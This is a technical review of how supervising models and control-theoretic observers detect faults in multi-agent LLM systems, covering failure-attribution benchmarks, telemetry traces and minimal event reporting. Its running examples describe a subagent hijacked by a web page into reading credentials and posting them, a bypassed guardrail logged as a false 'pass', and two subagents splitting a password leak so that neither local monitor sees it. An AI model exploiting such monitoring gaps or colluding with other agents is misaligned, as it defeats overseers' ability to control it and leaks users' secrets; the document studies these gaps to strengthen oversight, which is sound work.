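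The risk also depends on the kind of action. If training teaches a subagent never to open the credentials file without permission, the user wants that conformity. Prat's problem concerns decisions that need judgement, such as whether to stop and ask a question or which of two repairs to attempt. If developers reward subagents for looking diligent in their logs, they may get subagents that run many unnecessary tests and avoid an unusual but correct repair.

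## Can a supervising model find the fault when it has the full log?

A monitor can overlook evidence of a fault even when the log contains it. In the web-page example, the planner could accept the run even though the log includes k, the credential read that is evidence of the hijacking. If the log leaves out k, developers can fix that by recording more, but more records won't help a planner that overlooks the ones it already has.

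### Missing or unused?

Researchers can test whether a log is missing evidence by adding a record and giving the longer log to the same reader. If the reader then finds more faults, the shorter log lacked something useful. To test whether evidence is going unused, they can give the same log to several readers. If one reliably finds faults that the others miss, the log contained the evidence and the others didn't use it.

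Xu's early benchmark showed that the failure of every reader doesn't prove the evidence is missing. Adding a record can also lower the score, even when the record contains useful evidence, because it makes the log longer.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of comparison on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each run, the reader had to name the component responsible for the failure and the step where the failure became inevitable.

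| What the reader received | Right component | Right step |
| :- | -: | -: |
| The full log | 66% | 30% |
| The log without the task description, agent settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| The log without the input to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Only the output of each step | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because an output shows what an agent wrote but not what it had been told. If a subagent reports the wrong year, the planner may have given it that year, or the subagent may have misread a source. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the failures in an older collection, developers can't reliably assign blame from outputs alone.

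Even with the full log, the model reading it named the wrong step in 70% of runs, and much of this error came from how it read the log. On the same full logs, a method that looked up individual fields as needed found the right step in 30.3% of runs, while one that repeatedly halved the log to narrow down the error found it in only 12.9%. Some of the errors may reflect doubtful labels, since the human annotators initially agreed at 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

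### Naming the agent and the step

This task is called *failure attribution*. It began with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark has 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. The decisive step in a run is the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

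*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The misreading is the decisive step, although the wrong answer also appears afterwards.

In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step at fault, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from simply prompting newer models. Other researchers built more elaborate procedures. EMFA (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*)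 traces how errors spread between steps. BLADE examines how each agent used the information it received. AgentScope (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing with Insights*) checks a run against a list of expected relations.

| Method and model | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
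| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE, Jev | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| AgentScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not reported | 36.5% | Not reported | 25.9% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The plain-prompt scores for the hand-designed team differ by multiples of 3.6 points, which implies a test set of only 28 runs, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 at identifying the faulty step by a single run. But no method in the table reached 40% on that task for the hand-designed team, whose runs average 29 steps, compared with nine for the automatic teams.

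Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because one agent may act many times in a run. Bi and colleagues don't report an agent score because, they argue, a method can score well by guessing whichever agent is most often at fault. A planner could use the agent's name to decide whose work to redo, but it would need to know the step to undo the damage.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the model reading the log can hold evidence it does not use. They trained probes, simple classifiers like those in MCAIR, on the hidden states of small open models. When prompted, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the automatic teams' runs, but a probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled failures and the prompted model did not. The probe may have done better partly by learning where errors usually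 fall in this benchmark.

Errors that researchers plant are far easier to find than natural ones. On Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with planted errors, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% of the natural failures from the same system. Guo and colleagues found that the planted step could be identified in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs because it was the only one that didn't match the system's progress record. They removed this clue before testing. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution accuracy on them is already close to the maximum.

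### How AgentScope works

AgentScope, published in September 2026, splits the diagnosis into three stages:

1. It turns the run into a graph. Each step becomes a node that lists who acted, the purpose, the reasoning, the action and any sign that information was missing. Links show which steps depend on which.
2. It checks the graph for ten types of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, repeating steps without progress, or stopping too early. Each check gives a language model a narrow question and the relevant parts of the run. AgentScope keeps every violation it finds as a candidate, along with the evidence.
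3. It rereads the whole run and chooses the candidate that best explains the bad outcome. This may not be the earliest error, since an agent may have corrected an earlier one.

One of the checks is whether an action fits the purpose stated just before it. In the web-page example, this check could compare "write the summary" with a call that opens a credentials file. The mismatch is easier to spot in that pair than in a transcript of 100 steps.

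Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs they made by planting failures in successful ones. With GPT-4o and no access to the correct answers, AgentScope found the right step in 30.0% of runs. Asking the model about each step in turn found the right step in 8.9% of runs, and giving it the whole run at once found it in 2.1%. AgentScope also named the right type of failure in 43.6% of runs, compared with 20.6% for a single prompt that listed the types.

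This test suits AgentScope unusually well, because the researchers planted the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for. On Who&When, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did no better than asking about each step. Both methods scored 25.4% on the automatic teams, and on the hand-designed team AgentScope scored 22.4% against 24.1% for asking about each step. Bi and colleagues explain that GPT-5.1 often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, while the benchmark's labeled error is usually the first mistake.

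They also report that AgentScope came within three steps of the right answer in up to 77.8% of the automatic teams' runs. A window of three steps either way can cover seven steps of a nine-step run, so this figure is weak evidence of precision.

### Why structure may help more than extra text

AgentScope's graph comes from the log, so it can't contain more evidence than the log does (the data-processing inequality). Any improvement must come from using that evidence better, as with FaithDetector.

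Structure may help because the model answers many small questions, each with the relevant facts side by side, instead of judging a long run all at once. Keeping several candidates until the end also prevents the model from settling on the first suspicious step.

BLADE is the best test of this idea. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then classifies whether the receiving agent used that information faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The final judgement is based on the full run and these findings, and can still place the fault at any step.

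In runs from DyLAN, a team of agents that debate, the model named the right step 52.6% of the time without this help. Adding the links between steps raised the score only to 53.9%, and adding the findings about how agents used information raised it to 56.6%. When Guo and colleagues attached the same links and findings to the wrong pairs of steps, the score fell to 52.0%. The shuffled version contained the same kind of extra text, so the improvement must have come from connecting each finding to the right steps.

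Checking more connections didn't reliably help either. BLADE examined only 13% to 23% as many connections as an exhaustive check, and matched or beat it on three sets of runs.

The two methods differ greatly in the resources they use. With GPT-4o, AgentScope took about 25 seconds on a run of four steps, and about 750 seconds and 242 model calls on one of 120 steps. A planner could wait 750 seconds after an incident, but not before every risky action. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's model calls cost about $1.90 in total for all 1,228 runs in their study.

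### Faults in telemetry

The telemetry traces described earlier are made up of *spans*. Each span records one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a message between agents (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*).

In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether language models could find faults in such traces. They ran five applications on five inputs each, once normally and once with each of ten faults, which gave 25 clean traces and 250 faulty ones. Each span contains an identifier, name, kind of operation, status, start time and duration, and usually the input and output. Each decision by a guardrail, a check that blocks forbidden requests, has its own span.

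The median trace was about 108,000 tokens long and the longest about 638,000, so the researchers also made a compact version with one line per span, showing its duration, output size, the number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. Each model ranked the most likely faults. The table shows how many times out of 25 traces the true fault was among the top three.

| Fault | What the trace shows | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
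| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| A tool fails | An error status | 24 | 25 |
| A message to another agent times out | An error status | 23 | 20 |
| A tool responds slowly | A delay of 15 seconds | 11 | 9 |
| Another agent responds slowly | A longer wait, often hidden by normal variation | 7 | 13 |
| An agent repeats the same tool call | At least three identical calls | 2 | 6 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | A different tool from the clean run | 3 | 5 |
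| A task goes to the wrong agent | A different agent from the clean run | 10 | 3 |
| An oversized response fills the context | Output over 1.3 times the normal size | 0 | 1 |
| A tool's output is corrupted | Different content from the clean run | 4 | 5 |
| A guardrail lets a forbidden request through | The decision "pass" | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro's first choice of fault was correct in only 24.8% of faulty traces. It located the responsible component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both the fault and the component right in 22%. It recognised 22 of the 25 clean traces as clean. Nearly half of its first choices changed on a rerun, though its overall accuracy barely moved.

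The repeated calls are a clear case of unused evidence, because the compact trace prints the number of repetitions. A short program could find them, but it would have to exclude normal repetitions. In one trace, for example, the agent framework itself checked its queue 1,591 times.

When a guardrail is bypassed, however, the trace contains a false "pass" that looks like a real one. To tell them apart, a supervisor needs to know which requests the policy forbids, either from permissions recorded in the log or from a separate copy of the policy. Wang and colleagues list permissions as a separate kind of information that a log may or may not record.

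Zhang and colleagues also gave some models a clean trace of the same input for comparison. This raised Qwen3-14B's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. Without the clean trace, a model could see the size and duration but not what was normal. The comparison didn't help with bypassed guardrails, since both traces recorded "pass", and it made corrupted outputs slightly harder to detect.

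A longer log was no better than the compact one. DeepSeek-v4-pro's first choice was right in 21.6% of the full traces, which cost $16.45 to read, compared with $1.91 for the compact logs.

Even when a fault is visible, its effects can appear far from its cause. In ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call by a second, and the whole run took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few runs that slowed much more account for much of the average.

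### Warnings while the run is still going

A supervisor may not need to identify a fault to notice that a run has stopped making progress. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) tested simple warnings, which need no extra model calls, on a planner with a search agent and an execution agent. The software raised a warning when, for example, the planner repeated an action, several steps brought no new sources or facts, or tools kept failing.

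Of 165 runs on a set of research questions, 67 failed to produce a usable answer, and 56 of those had triggered at least one warning. In those 56 runs, the agents used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning.

However, stopping every run that triggers a warning would be a mistake. The study counts 83 such runs, so 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer had also triggered a warning. In one of them, the execution agent failed three times in a row, but the planner still produced a well-supported answer. Li and colleagues therefore treat a warning as a reason to change the search strategy or ask for better evidence.

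In a trial on ten tasks, eight produced usable answers. The share of tokens used after a warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%, but the second figure comes from a single failed run. The full study used only one agent system, with a limit of eight planning steps.

The warnings detect a lack of progress, not wrong answers. When the researchers checked 30 of the usable answers, only 12 were correct. In the web-page example, the hijacked subagent makes steady progress and repeats nothing, so these warnings probably wouldn't stop it.

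### Why a live supervisor has a harder job

Failure attribution assumes the run is already known to have failed. Who&When, AgentErrata, and Chen and colleagues' collection contain only failed runs. A method that must always name a step would also name one in a flawless run. The telemetry study does include clean traces, but 25 are too few to measure how often a supervisor would raise false alarms in normal use.

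Models tested on full logs often get other help that a live supervisor lacks. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, the models were given the correct answer to the task. Without it, the best log-reading method's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% in identifying the faulty component and from 30.3% to 26.1% in identifying the faulty step.

The readers also saw each run after it had ended, when its consequences were visible. In Magentic-One runs, they found the decisive step 52% of the time if it came in the last third, but 8% if it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error may become visible only when later work fails. Those errors are the most useful ones for a live supervisor to catch, before the agents build on them.

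These failures are mostly mistakes, broken tools and planted errors, and few involve deliberate concealment. No agent tries to make its actions look innocent, as some did in Storf and colleagues' tests of monitors. The closest case is the forged "pass", which the models almost never noticed.

A hijacked subagent may also finish its assignment correctly, and a planner that opens the log only after a failure would then never look for k.

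## How short can a report be before oversight fails?

If the software sends k up with the result, the planner can learn about that event without opening the log. In the web-page example, this could take a single bit recording whether the subagent read the credentials file. A 1,500-token summary can omit that bit, so a report's length is a poor guide to whether it is sufficient. The design problem is to find the smallest set of events that still lets the planner tell forbidden runs from permitted ones.

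Control theorists call this *sensor selection*, because in a factory each kind of event needs a sensor. The software around a subagent can usually record an event with little effort, and most of the work is in the planner's reading.

### The smallest sets for the web-page example

The planner always receives d. To reveal the hijacking, the only other event it needs is k, as the earlier comparison of logs showed.

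The required set depends on the rule. Suppose again that some assignments need the credentials to log in, so the user permits a read or a post, but not a post after a read. The table shows what the planner receives under this rule.

| Events sent up, besides d | r w d | r x w d | r k w d | r k x w d (forbidden) | Can the planner recognise the forbidden run? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| k | d | d | k d | k d | No |
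| x | d | x d | d | x d | No |
| k and x | d | x d | k d | k x d | Yes |
| k and x, both shown as s | d | s d | s d | s s d | Yes |

In the last row, the planner can't tell a read from a post, but it can count them. *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2008) gives a similar example, in which observing only one of two events isn't enough, but observing both under the same label is. In the web-page example, counting would fail if an honest subagent could post twice.

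Preventing the forbidden run requires less reporting than recognising it, because software that holds each request before it is sent needs only k to be reported.

The deadline for detecting a fault also affects which events the observer must watch. In another of Cassez and Tripakis's examples, a fault leads to the events a, b and a again, while a healthy run contains a single a or a single b. An observer who must recognise the fault within two steps has to watch both events. If three steps are acceptable, watching a is enough, because only a faulty run produces it twice.

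### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The two-copy test described earlier can check a given set of events quickly, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete. Cassez and Tripakis prove this using *cliques*, groups of points in a network that are all linked to each other.

Each point in the network becomes an event. For every pair of points without a link, there is a faulty run in which the fault is followed by those two events, while the healthy run produces no events. An observer misses a fault only if the report omits both events of some unlinked pair, so a designer can safely omit a group of events only if their points are all linked to one another. The largest group that can be omitted is therefore the network's largest clique, and no known algorithm finds that quickly in every network.

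The proof also shows why a designer can't decide which events to omit by judging each one separately. Omitting either a or b may be safe even though omitting both is not.

A simple method is to start with every event and remove one at a time, putting it back if the remaining set fails the test. This ends with a set that can't shrink further, but another set may be smaller or cost less. *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control* (Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz, 2005) gives an example with four events, α, β, γ and λ, which cost 7, 4, 5 and 2 to observe. A supervisor can enforce the rule if it sees α or any two of the others. Observing α alone uses the fewest events, but β and λ together cost only 6. A designer who removes β, γ and λ in turn ends up with α and misses the lower-cost pair.

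The number of tokens needed to report a kind of event to a planner depends on how often it occurs and how long each entry is. Reporting three rare kinds of event can take fewer tokens than reporting one that happens at every step.

Rohloff and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest. This limit matters less when there are few types of event. With 20 types there are about a million combinations, which a computer can try one by one if the model is small, but with 60 there are about 10^18.

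### Reporting some events only after others

The events the planner needs can change during a run. In the login variant, a post matters only after a credential read, so the software can report every credential read (k) but report posts (x) only after one has occurred. Suppose that out of 1,000 honest runs, 900 post a summary, 50 read a credential to log in, and 50 do neither. Reporting both events throughout produces 950 entries, while reporting x only after k produces 50. The forbidden run still appears as k x d.

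Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, call this kind of arrangement a *dynamic observer*. In their example, an observer watches for event *a*, then switches that sensor off and watches for event *b*, which takes half as much energy as running both sensors.

Testing a given dynamic observer is still fast. Cassez and Tripakis use a game to find all the observers that would work within a fixed deadline. One player chooses which events to watch, and the other tries to produce a faulty run and a healthy run that look the same. Their method can take doubly exponential time, so it suits only small models.

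Switching can fail if messages arrive late. Hou, Weng and Li (2023), in *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays*, describe a system in which an observer sees b and then orders the sensor for a to switch on. The report of b can take one unit of time and the order another two. By then, a may already have happened unseen, in which case the faulty run looks like a healthy one. Hou and colleagues therefore accept a switching policy only if it works for every possible delay.

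A planner that waits for k before asking for reports of x runs the same risk. The software beside the subagent can avoid it by recording both events continuously and deciding locally what to forward. The planner then doesn't have to send an instruction first, and it can still ask for an entry that the software didn't forward.

### Planning with a condensed model

So far, the planner has used reports to recognise forbidden runs. It also uses them to decide what should happen next, and for that it needs a model that contains only some of the events. Zhong and Wonham introduced the theory of such arrangements, called *hierarchical supervisory control*, in 1990. An upper-level supervisor makes decisions using a condensed model, and the lower level has to carry them out in the full system.

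*Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) calls the aim *hierarchical consistency*. A supervisor designed on the condensed model should never leave a task stuck and should permit as much as the best supervisor designed on the full model.

One requirement is that the lower level must be able to block any event the planner forbids, such as posts. The planner can also wrongly treat an event as unavoidable when software could prevent it by blocking an earlier step that the condensed model omits. A condition called *local control consistency* rules this out. If an unblockable event in the planner's model can still occur, it must be able to occur through hidden steps that nobody can block.

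The other requirement is the *observer property*. If the condensed history so far can lead to a certain completed history in the planner's model, the real system must be able to complete the work that way from its actual state. Despite its name, the property has nothing to do with who is watching.

The web-page example shows how this can fail. Suppose software blocks posts after a credential read, so the complete runs are r w d, r x w d and r k w d. If the planner's model contains only x and d, an empty history can still lead to x d. But the subagent may already have saved the file or read the credentials, and no run includes a post after either step, so the planner could wait for a post that will never come.

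| Events in the planner's model | Does the observer property hold? | Does the model include the credential read? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| d | Yes | No |
| k, d | No | Yes |
| x, d | No | No |
| k, x, w, d | Yes | Yes |

A model that contains only d satisfies the property because every unfinished run can still reach d. Result-only reporting therefore satisfies the property even though it hides the hijacking completely. With k and d, the planner can detect every credential read, but it may still predict one when none is possible any more. That error matters only if the plan depends on a login. A model that includes k and satisfies the property must contain every event except r.

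Condensation can save a lot of computation without any loss of control. Komenda and Masopust tested it by enforcing four rules on an engineering model of the patient table in an MRI scanner. The supervisors built on condensed models had 3,768 states in total, compared with 213,359 for those built on the full models, and enforced the rules just as permissively. For the largest rule, the direct calculation ran out of memory after 74 minutes, while the condensed one took about 12 seconds.

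One of the rules mentioned only ten events, but a model with just those ten wasn't enough to match the best supervisor. A condensed model with 16 of the system's 32 events was enough. A planner may likewise need reports of events that its rules never mention.

### Histories that look alike only from above

The designer of a condensed model decides which events the model contains, called *high-level* events, and which events the software records, called *observable* events. A high-level event can go unrecorded, and the software can record events that the model leaves out. The planner receives only events that are both high-level and observable.

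A supervisor with the full log can distinguish anything the planner can distinguish using the shared events, because the log contains all of them. *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation: Where Observation Consistency Becomes Decidable* (Miao, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reverse fails. To make the example concrete, suppose a subagent works through a list of questions. It answers each one either from a cache (a) or by asking an outside service (x, which here doesn't mean a post), and then marks the question complete (c). The log records a and c, while the planner's model contains x and c.

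| History in the planner's model | What the planner receives | What the log can contain |
| :- | :- | :- |
| c (answered from the cache) | c | a c, or a c a if the next question has begun |
| x c (answered by the outside service) | c | c, or c a if the next question has begun |

The planner can't tell the two histories apart, but no log could come from both. Anyone with the log can tell that the subagent used the outside service, because the entry for the cache is missing. Suppose the user wants the subagent to stop after using that service. The planner would conclude from its condensed model that nobody can enforce this rule, but a supervisor with the log could.

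*Observation consistency* excludes such cases. Let Q(s) be the high-level events in a run s, P(s) its observable events, and P′(t) the observable events in a high-level history t. The condition is that for any two histories t and t′ with P′(t) = P′(t′), there are runs s and s′ with

Q(s) = t, Q(s′) = t′ and P(s) = P(s′)

Observation consistency requires that if two histories look alike to the planner, at least one pair of real runs behind them also looks alike in the log. This keeps the planner from wrongly rejecting a rule. When observation consistency holds and the rule doesn't conflict with completing the task, the rule is normal in the condensed model exactly when it is normal in the full system. The same result for observability, which is weaker than normality, requires a further condition.

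If the user's rule isn't normal, the planner must use a stricter one, and observation consistency doesn't guarantee that it will find the best one. Komenda and Masopust show this with a small system, whose events we can again give meanings. A subagent can read a confidential file (b), open a network connection (a) and send a message (c). It can send a message without first opening a connection unless it has read the file. The log records a and c, the planner's model contains b and c, and the rule forbids c after b.

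A supervisor with the log can permit messages until it sees a connection, because a message sent before any connection can't follow a read. The planner never receives the connection event a, so it can't rule out an earlier read and has to forbid every message. Observation consistency still holds, because the runs a c (connection, message) and b a c (read, connection, message) look the same in the log and correspond to the two histories that the planner can't tell apart.

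*Modified observation consistency* is stricter. For every real run s, and every history t′ that looks like Q(s) to the planner, there must be a run s′ with Q(s′) = t′ and P(s′) = P(s). In the messaging example, no such s′ exists for the run c, because every run with both a read and a message also leaves a connection in the log. When the modified condition holds, the best normal rule in the condensed model is also the best in the full system, again provided that it doesn't conflict with completing the task. The planner then doesn't block more than it needs to.

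Neither condition helps if the designer left the dangerous event out of the planner's model. Without k in the model, the planner can't express a rule about credential reads.

### No general test for consistency

Boutin and colleagues introduced observation consistency in 2011 and left open whether an algorithm could check it. Masopust (2012) proved in *A Note on Undecidability of Observation Consistency for Non-Regular Languages* that no algorithm can check it for a class of systems slightly more expressive than finite automata, but the question remained open for finite automata themselves.

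In a 2020 conference paper, Komenda and Masopust claimed that the condition was decidable for finite automata. They reduced it to a comparison between two automata that read pairs of events, one from each of two histories. But such an automaton treats different orders of the same steps as different strings, even when they describe the same pair of histories. If each history is a then c, for example, the automaton can read one history before the other or alternate between them. In 2022, they withdrew the claim, writing that "our reasoning was incomplete". They kept the part of the result showing that any check of the condition would be PSPACE-hard.

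In September 2026, Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved that no algorithm can check either condition for every finite automaton, even when the system has only five events, two of them observable and three high-level. Claude and Codex had independently suggested the mathematical objects the proof relies on.

The difficulty arises because the log can grow without limit while the planner's history stays the same, or the reverse. A designer may still be able to settle the question for a particular system, but no single method works for all systems.

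A designer does not have to check the two conditions. Komenda and Masopust show that both hold if the software records every event in the planner's model, or if the planner's model contains every event in the log. The first option suits short reports better because the planner's model can stay small. In the question-answering example, the designer could either record x or add a to the planner's model.

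### At least one report in every loop

Miao and colleagues also found a large class of systems that an algorithm can check. A system belongs to this class if every cycle in its automaton contains an event that is both observable and high-level. A designer can test for this by deleting all such events and checking that no cycle remains, which takes time proportional to the automaton's size. If a system with 1,000 states passes, at most 999 other events can occur in a row before the planner receives something.

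Checking consistency is then PSPACE-complete, so it can still take too long on a large model. A system can also pass the test for cycles and still be inconsistent. The question-answering example does this because c occurs in every round.

For subagents, this suggests a cautious rule that every loop should contain at least one event that the software records and the planner's model includes. The rule follows only by analogy, because the theorem applies to finite automata and nobody has one for a subagent built on a language model. The theorem also concerns whether an algorithm can check the condensed model, not whether a silent loop does harm.

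Software could follow the rule by sending a short progress report after every ten tool calls, so the planner is never more than ten calls behind. Counting calls is safer than using a clock, because a fast loop can make hundreds of calls in a minute. A report that says only "still working" limits the gap between reports, but the planner can't learn anything about k from it.

Counts by type would reveal k, but they omit the order of events. In the login variant, "one credential read, one post" is harmless unless the read came first, in which case it is forbidden. The software should therefore list the few risky events in order and count the rest. It must still check each risky request before letting it through.

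### What each kind of report costs

The following calculation uses assumed figures, and actual figures vary widely between tasks. A subagent makes 80 tool calls, and each call with its output takes 500 tokens. Its written summary takes 1,500 tokens. An event list has one entry for each of eight risky calls and one progress report after every ten calls, which makes 16 entries of 25 tokens each. The text then stays in the planner's context for 20 more turns.

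| What the planner reads | Tokens | Tokens processed over 20 further turns | Does it reveal k? |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Full log | 40,000 | 800,000 | Yes, if the log records it and the planner notices it |
| Summary | 1,500 | 30,000 | Only if the subagent mentions it |
| Event list | 400 | 8,000 | Yes, if credential reads are on the list |
| Summary and event list | 1,900 | 38,000 | Yes, if credential reads are on the list |

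Adding the event list makes the summary about 27% longer, but the two together still contain less than 5% as many tokens as the full log. Caching can reduce the compute needed to process the text repeatedly, but the text takes up the same space in the planner's context.

The list is short because it contains only event types that someone chose in advance, so it can omit a theft that the full log would show. A separate monitor could read the full 40,000-token log once and keep that text out of the planner's context.

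Shell commands make the list longer, because one command can do almost anything and its name reveals little. If all 80 calls were shell commands, including their text at 100 tokens each would bring the list and progress reports to 8,200 tokens, about a fifth of the full log. Separate tools for reading files and sending requests would let the software report the same actions in 25 tokens each.

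## What changes with many subagents and several levels?

A short list of a subagent's events is enough to catch a fault that the subagent commits alone. But two subagents can each do part of it, and then neither list contains a forbidden step.

Suppose a user wants a data-import tool and a setup guide to share with an outside contractor. Subagent A builds the tool and writes the guide, and subagent B emails the guide to the contractor. A needs the database password to test the tool, so its assignment lets it read the credentials file. To make the guide complete, A pastes in the settings that worked, including the password, and saves the guide in a folder that both subagents use.

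Suppose A reads the credentials and then saves the guide with the password in it. If B sends the guide after A saves it, the password reaches the contractor. If B sends the guide between A's two steps, it sends an earlier version and the password stays inside the company, an outcome the user accepts.

A's monitor has no grounds to flag either run, because A had permission to read the file and sent nothing out. B's monitor has none either, because B read no credentials and sent the right file to the right address. Even the earlier rule against any request after a credential read misses the leak if each monitor applies it to only one subagent. The colluding coding agents in Hagag and colleagues' tests exploited the same gap.

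| Run | A's log | B's log | One log of both, in order |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| B sends the guide first (permitted) | k w | x | k x w |
| A adds the password first (forbidden) | k w | x | k w x |

The planner needs more than both logs, because it receives k w and x in either case. It also needs to know the order of w and x and whether both events concern the same file. A version number can provide both pieces of information. If A's save created version 4 of the guide and B sent version 4, the password went out, but if B sent version 3, it didn't. Timestamps give the order only if the two clocks agree closely enough.

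A real log may show that A saved the guide but not what A put in it. The supervisor would then have to treat anything A saves after the read as if it contained the password, and would block some harmless files.

### When one local observer is enough

The earlier definition of diagnosability assumes a single observer. *Codiagnosability* extends it to several observers who each see part of a run and don't share what they see. Zhang (2020), in *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction*, credits Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis with first studying it, in 2000.

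A system is codiagnosable if there is a number n such that, whenever at least n events follow a fault, at least one local observer can be certain that a fault occurred. Let Pᵢ(s) be what observer i sees of a run s. For every run s that ends in a fault, and every continuation t of at least n events, there must be some observer i for whom

every possible run u with Pᵢ(u) = Pᵢ(st) contains a fault

Different observers may catch different faults. In the guide example, neither observer ever becomes certain that a fault occurred, because each local log also fits the permitted run. But if no assignment allowed anyone to read the credentials, whichever observer saw k would know immediately.

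A designer can therefore make local monitoring sufficient by turning part of a joint fault into a local one. For example, the planner could forbid A from saving anything in a shared folder after reading the credentials. A's own monitor could then catch the leak at w, but A could no longer test the tool and then finish the guide.

Showing that a system is not codiagnosable requires a faulty run and, for each observer, a clean run that looks the same to that observer. With m observers, the test has to follow m + 1 copies of the model, so 1,000 states and four observers give up to 10^15 combinations. Zhang's algorithm and an earlier hardness proof together establish that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no test that stays efficient as the number of observers grows.

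### Sending the records to a coordinator

A coordinator that collects the local records can recognise some faults that no local observer can. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives an example that we can apply to refunds. One subagent approves refunds (a) and another pays them (b). Approvals and payments alternate in acceptable runs, as in a b a b, while a bad run ends with extra payments.

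After the run a b b, the approver's observer has seen one approval, which fits the acceptable run a b. The payer's observer has seen two payments, which fits a b a b. Neither observer can detect the problem alone, but a coordinator can by comparing the one approval with the two payments. Here it needs only the counts, whereas in the guide example it needs the order.

*Joint observability* describes what such a coordinator can decide. *Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) uses finite automata to define the set L of possible runs and the set K of acceptable ones. Each observer has unlimited memory and records every event it can see, but the observers don't communicate during the run. When the run ends, they send their full records to the coordinator, which must decide whether the run was in K. A correct decision rule exists exactly when every acceptable run differs from every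 unacceptable run in at least one observer's record.

Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that a program can always determine whether this condition holds for one observer, but that no program can do so for two or more. The two-copy test works for a single observer because both copies move through the visible events together. With two observers, one copy can run far ahead on A's events while lagging behind on B's, and the test would have to store the unmatched events, whose number can grow without limit.

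This rules out a general test of designs, but a coordinator can still compare two version numbers in a particular case. An algorithm can also check some useful classes of system.

Tripakis found one such class, in which two neighbouring events can always swap places if no single observer sees both. It includes the case where the designer has no model and lets L contain every sequence of events. A rule then passes if someone with a single ordered log of all the visible events could apply it, and if it never depends on the order of two events unless a single observer sees both. The guide rule fails because it depends on the order of w and x. Having one observer see both would fix this. The software that stores the shared folder is a natural choice, since it handles both A's save and B's opening of the file.

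Another approach is to collect the records more often. *Decentralized Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Synchronizations* (Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu, 2017) limits how many events can occur between collections. If each event is visible to at least one observer, an algorithm can check the design, because only finitely many sequences fit between two collections. Collecting after each event preserves the full order, but collecting after every two may not, since w x and x w then look the same. The coordinator must know how many events have occurred, so the method suits agents that take turns better than agents that run freely.

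Simplifying the local reports doesn't necessarily help. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026), each of two observers sends only one bit, and the coordinator outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Even then, no algorithm can always determine whether suitable rules for the observers exist. An algorithm does exist if the coordinator raises an alarm whenever either observer does, but that arrangement would miss the extra refund because neither observer has enough information to tell when to raise an alarm.

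### A message board outside the expected channels

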